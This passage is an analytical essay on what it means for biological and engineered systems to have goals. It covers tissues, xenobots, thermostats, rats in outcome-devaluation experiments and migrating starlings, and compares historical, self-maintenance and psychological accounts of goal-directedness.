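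Critics object that tissues just follow the laws of chemistry, so calling them intelligent is anthropomorphism. Levin and Resnik reply that human brains follow those laws too. If that ruled out goals, people wouldn't have any either. This defeats the objection, but it doesn't show that any particular tissue has a goal. Levin and Resnik accept this, and say that we can learn a system's abilities only by disturbing it in experiments, not by judging how complex or purposeful it looks.

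Other critics accuse them of abandoning materialism by bringing back the mental terms that biologists have worked since the 1950s to replace. They answer that they don't assume minds are separate from physics, and that some physical mechanism underlies every goal-directed system. In theory, one could describe a computer by applying Maxwell's equations to its electrons, but a programmer needs to know the algorithm. This is a good defence, because a description can leave out physical details without contradicting them.

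The emphasis on discovery is less convincing, because a mistaken idea can also lead to a discovery. Johannes Kepler found his third law while looking for musical harmonies in the motions of the planets. Levin and Resnik also concede that the best explanation of simple homeostasis may not mention agency. By their own standard, the case for saying a thermostat has a goal is then weak, because the rule "heat when it is cold" predicts its behaviour about as well as a goal does.

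### Moving a part out of its place

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, distinguish whether it is useful to describe a system as having goals from whether the system could have them. To test the second, they imagine moving a living system to a random place in its biologically normal environment, which contains the things it usually interacts with. If it can maintain itself and reproduce there for a while, it is a candidate for having goals. If it can do so only in a particular position within something larger, any goal probably belongs to the larger system.

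| System | Where it goes | What happens | Candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene | Elsewhere in the nucleus | The cell generally can't copy it | No |
| Cell | Elsewhere in the body | Many types survive and some divide | Often |
| Organ | Elsewhere in the body | It dies unless a surgeon reconnects it | Rarely |
| Organoid (organ-like tissue grown from stem cells) | Elsewhere in the laboratory | It dies outside its special growing conditions | No |
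| Honeybee colony | Elsewhere in the countryside | It grows and divides | Yes |

The test's results depend on which environment the investigator chooses. Bourrat and Barron admit that this choice is partly arbitrary, and compare it to the reference-class problem in probability. For example, our estimate of a 60-year-old smoker's chance of reaching 80 depends on whether we compare her with all 60-year-olds or only with smokers. An organoid would die on a laboratory bench but might survive anywhere in a dish of warm nutrient fluid. If the investigator chose the dish as its environment, the organoid might therefore pass at least the self-maintenance part of the test. Likewise, a human skin cell can live in a culture dish but not in a pond, where an amoeba would thrive, and a bee colony would starve in a valley without flowers.

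Whether regulation is enough for having a goal matters less for organs, because even in a machine built to keep hearts alive, someone has to attach the heart's vessels to the right tubes.

The test also measures something different from regulation, because Bourrat and Barron consider only the goals of survival and reproduction. When the wind blows a worker honeybee off course, she corrects her flight towards the hive. On her own she would soon die, and she couldn't found a new colony, so the colony is the better candidate for having these goals. That seems right for reproduction, but an investigator who wanted to know where the bee was heading would still have to disturb her flight.

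The test is more helpful for the hypothalamus, which is central to regulating body temperature but can't survive outside the brain. The control loop also includes the skin and muscles, so it makes sense to attribute the goal to the animal.

Bourrat and Barron then ask whether mentioning a goal helps to explain anything. A full account of how the heart works would fill a book, but "the heart is for pumping blood" is often all a reader needs, even though the heart is a poor candidate for having goals. Many biologists call a description "teleonomic" if it treats a system as if it had a goal. The term dates from 1958. In *Teleonomy*, Dresow and Love (2023) question whether it is a useful replacement for "teleological".

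Such shorthand can also mislead. Biologists once believed that worker bees existed to serve the queen, which hid the fact that the workers collectively control her. Bourrat and Barron therefore recommend using goals to generate hypotheses about the mechanism, but they don't take a useful description as proof that the goal is real.

### Goals that come from selection or design

On historical accounts, the function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make the sound of a heartbeat, because pumping is what helped the animal's ancestors to survive. Likewise, the goal of a behaviour is whatever explains why selection favoured it. An advantage of this view is that it allows for failure, since a diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. Someone who looked only at present behaviour couldn't say what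 a broken thermostat was failing to do, because it no longer acts to restore 20 °C.

For machines, the relevant history is the design. The thermostat's designer built it to hold whatever temperature its owner chose, and the owner chose 20 °C. On this view, the thermostat has the goal of keeping the room at 20 °C only because of these two people's intentions.

Historical accounts have more trouble with newly made organisms. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating an exact physical copy of him by chance. The copy would talk and walk home as he did, but natural selection would not have shaped any part of it, so on a strict historical account it would have no goals.

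Xenobots are a less extreme case. The first ones have something like a design history, because a program selected their shapes for movement. The later ones, which assembled themselves, swim with cilia that normally move fluid over a frog embryo's skin. A historical theorist could say that the cilia still have the function of moving fluid, but not that the xenobots have the goal of swimming.

In *Biological Robots*, Levin argues that life on Earth is a single example, so biologists should test their theories on organisms that evolution didn't produce. Someone who thinks goals come from a history of selection could accept that a new organism has none until selection has acted on its descendants. That conclusion would be awkward if the organism corrected disturbances just as an evolved animal does. Levin and Resnik sensibly suggest that history explains how a network of cells came to exist,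 while the information in the network explains what it does now.

### Goals that come from self-maintenance

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, ground goals in how an organism currently maintains itself. The liver and lungs need the heart to pump, and the heart needs them, so pumping is the heart's function whatever its history, and a heart that stops is failing. On this view, Davidson's copy would have goals immediately. A xenobot that keeps its cells alive and repairs its wounds would at least have parts with functions of their own.

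Barandiaran and Rama extend this from the body to behaviour. Repeating a habit strengthens it, but a single habit isn't enough for a goal. An animal has many habits that depend on one another and together make up its way of life. Its goals are the results that guide its actions within this network of habits and help to maintain the network.

Barandiaran and Rama think a system has a goal only if failing to reach it has consequences. After failing, the agent might adjust what it does, try another method, or give up and turn to something else. They don't think a goal is simply a state in which a system tends to settle. If it were, the ultimate goal of every living thing would be to die, and a system could never fail, because wherever it ended up would be its goal.

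Their main example is an error that infants make at 8 to 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy in place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the infant watches, but after a few seconds' delay the infant often reaches for A again. Infants look at the people around them more after searching in the wrong place, and after further trials they start searching in B. This fits Barandiaran and Rama's view that the infant wants the toy, but an old habit overrides what it has just seen. If the goal were just wherever the infant ended up, it would be place A, and reaching there would not be a mistake.

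According to Barandiaran and Rama, a thermostat has only the goal its designer or user gave it. If the heater can't warm the room, the thermostat keeps signaling for heat, but its own survival doesn't depend on whether the room warms up. They would call such a machine goal-directed but not purposeful.

A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger is a harder case, because it stops working if it doesn't get there. Barandiaran and Rama could reply that the robot doesn't build or repair its own parts. The account also has to explain goals that harm the agent. A Pacific salmon swims upstream, spawns and dies, so its journey doesn't maintain its body. Barandiaran and Rama distinguish maintaining a way of behaving from maintaining a body. This helps to explain a smoker's habit but not the salmon's journey, since death ends the salmon's behaviour too.

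### Knowing and wanting

Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and other psychologists who study animal learning set a stricter standard. They count an animal's action as goal-directed only if the animal knows what the action causes and wants that result. *Actions and Habits* (2018) calls these conditions the belief criterion and the desire criterion.

The test for desire is outcome devaluation, which Christopher Adams used with his lever-pressing rats. The experimenter makes the result less valuable and sees whether the animal still works for it. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* describes this test in rats that had learned to press levers for food pellets and sucrose solution. The experimenters gave half the rats pellets for 15 minutes and then injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. On alternate days, these rats had sucrose and then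 a harmless injection of salt water. The other half became ill after sucrose instead. The rats couldn't use the levers during the five two-day cycles, so they couldn't learn that pressing a lever led to illness.

The experimenters then bring back the levers but deliver no food, so that the rat can't learn to stop pressing just by tasting the food again. If the rat knows which lever used to produce the food it now dislikes, it should press that lever less from the start.

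Rats often pass this test. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, rats that had learned to dislike their food pressed a lever much less than other rats, even though no food arrived during the test. If the dislike had no effect on pressing, a difference this large would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 experiments (F = 24.3).

In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats ate fewer of the pellets that the experimenters had paired with illness, but when no pellets were available they pressed the lever about as much as rats that had not become ill. When pressing produced pellets again, they pressed less than the other rats (F = 19.3). So they disliked the pellets, but their pressing didn't reflect this until they received the pellets again. We would expect this of a habit rather than of goal-directed behavior.

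It can be hard to predict which rats will pass a devaluation test. *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior* reports on three groups of rats that had earned the same number of rewards in training. Only two of the groups pressed the lever less after devaluation.

Regulation alone doesn't meet the psychologists' standard. A simple feedback loop could make a rat press a lever whenever its body was short of food, even if the rat had no idea what the lever did. The rat would stop pressing when it was full, much as a heater with a thermostat turns off when the room is warm.

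Some versions of the devaluation test can't rule out simple regulation. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats ate their fill of one of two foods and then had access to the levers for both foods for five minutes, without rewards. They pressed less on the lever for the food they had just eaten (F = 26.3). A single loop that sensed only the total amount of food in the body would have reduced pressing on both levers, but two loops, one for each food, could have produced the same result. Pairing a food with illness is a better test because the rat is still short of food when it gets the levers back.

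To test for belief, an experimenter could swap the foods that the two levers produce, let the rats learn the new arrangement, and then devalue one food. The rats should avoid the lever that now produces that food, rather than the one that used to. A thermostat seems to meet the desire criterion, because turning down the dial changes its behaviour at once, but it doesn't meet the belief criterion, because it wouldn't learn that a cooler had replaced its heater.

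This standard applies to actions rather than whole animals. A rat may press a lever out of habit and, on the same day, do something else because it knows what the result will be and wants it. A single action can also be partly habitual. *Actions and Habits* describes goal-directed and habitual control as two systems whose effects add together, which would explain why a rat may press less after devaluation without stopping.

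### What an experiment could settle

Some of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes three biological contexts in which people attribute goals. Two of these are the mid-twentieth-century debate about why living things in general seem directed towards ends and the debate about whether non-human animals are capable of goal-directed behaviour. A thermostat could have a goal in the sense that mattered to the cyberneticians of the 1940s but lack one in the sense that matters to Dickinson.

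Other claims lead to different predictions.

| Claim | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Treating the system as goal-directed makes it easier to control | Working on its parts achieves the same result with less effort |
| The system can maintain itself in a stated environment | It dies when someone moves it within that environment |
| Selection favoured a behaviour for its present effect | The behaviour spread before it had that effect |
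| Failure changes what the system does next | It repeats the same action however often the action fails |
| An animal acts because it wants the result | It keeps acting after the result has lost its value |

*Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) proposes search efficiency as the mark of cognition, which makes Levin's position easier to test. If a tissue reached its normal shape no faster than a random search would, that would be evidence against treating it as cognitive.

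If two worms were physically identical, but one had evolved and the other had come together by chance yesterday, both would respond in the same way to every disturbance, false sensor reading and devalued food. If a historical theorist says that only the first worm has goals, and Barandiaran and Rama say that both do, they still predict the same behaviour. They disagree about what the word "goal" should mean, so no experiment on the worms' present behaviour could settle the dispute.

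The agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun raises a similar issue. A historical theorist could say its goal was the coin, because training had rewarded it for reaching coins, and that it failed when the coin moved. Someone who looked only at its present behaviour would say it never had that goal. Both can agree about how training shaped the agent and where it will run in the next level. The historical description is useful for explaining what went wrong in training, but the behavioural one is more useful for predicting what the agent will do.

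The choice of word can still cause practical mistakes. If a biologist says that a tissue "wants" to rebuild a limb, a reader may expect the tissue to change its behaviour when the limb is no longer useful. Evidence of a set point for the limb's size wouldn't justify that expectation.

### Goals that are never reached

A system can have a goal it will never achieve. Levin and Resnik give the example of a political organisation that pursues a just society, though nobody may ever fully achieve one. On historical accounts, a sperm can have the goal of reaching an egg, though very few ever do. The rats in the devaluation tests press for food that the experimenter has stopped delivering, and what they have learned about the food can still guide their pressing.

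A set point can be out of reach in the same way. Suppose someone sets the thermostat to 40 °C in a room that would be 10 °C without its heater. The loop gain is still 9, but the heater can add at most 20 degrees, so it runs fully on and the room stays at 30 °C. An investigator may conclude that nothing is regulating the temperature.

She can find the set point by helping the system heat the room. If she adds heaters that alone would warm the room to 20 °C, the room settles at 38 °C and the thermostat's heater supplies 18 degrees of warming. If her heaters alone would warm it to 30 °C, the room settles at 39 °C and the thermostat's heater supplies 9 degrees. A line through these two results reaches zero output at 40 °C, which is the set point.

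This method doesn't work if the object of the goal no longer exists. Barandiaran and Rama give the examples of a migrating bird heading for a breeding ground that climate change has made unusable, and a musician training to perform in a concert hall that has been demolished. They argue that in both cases the goal still shapes what the agent does.

It is easy to attribute an unreachable goal to anything. For example, someone could say that a river is trying to reach the centre of the Earth and that the ground stops it. To make such a claim testable, an investigator has to say how the system would behave differently if it had another goal.

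She can do this with a migrating bird by changing its starting point. In 1958 the Dutch ornithologist Albert Perdeck reported catching thousands of starlings on their autumn migration through the Netherlands and releasing them in Switzerland. The young birds kept roughly their usual direction, and many ended up in southern France and Spain. The adults tended to change direction and head for their usual wintering area around northern France and southern England. The adults were therefore aiming for a place, while the young birds were following a direction. The experiment could have shown this even if the wintering area had been destroyed, because the birds couldn't see it from Switzerland.
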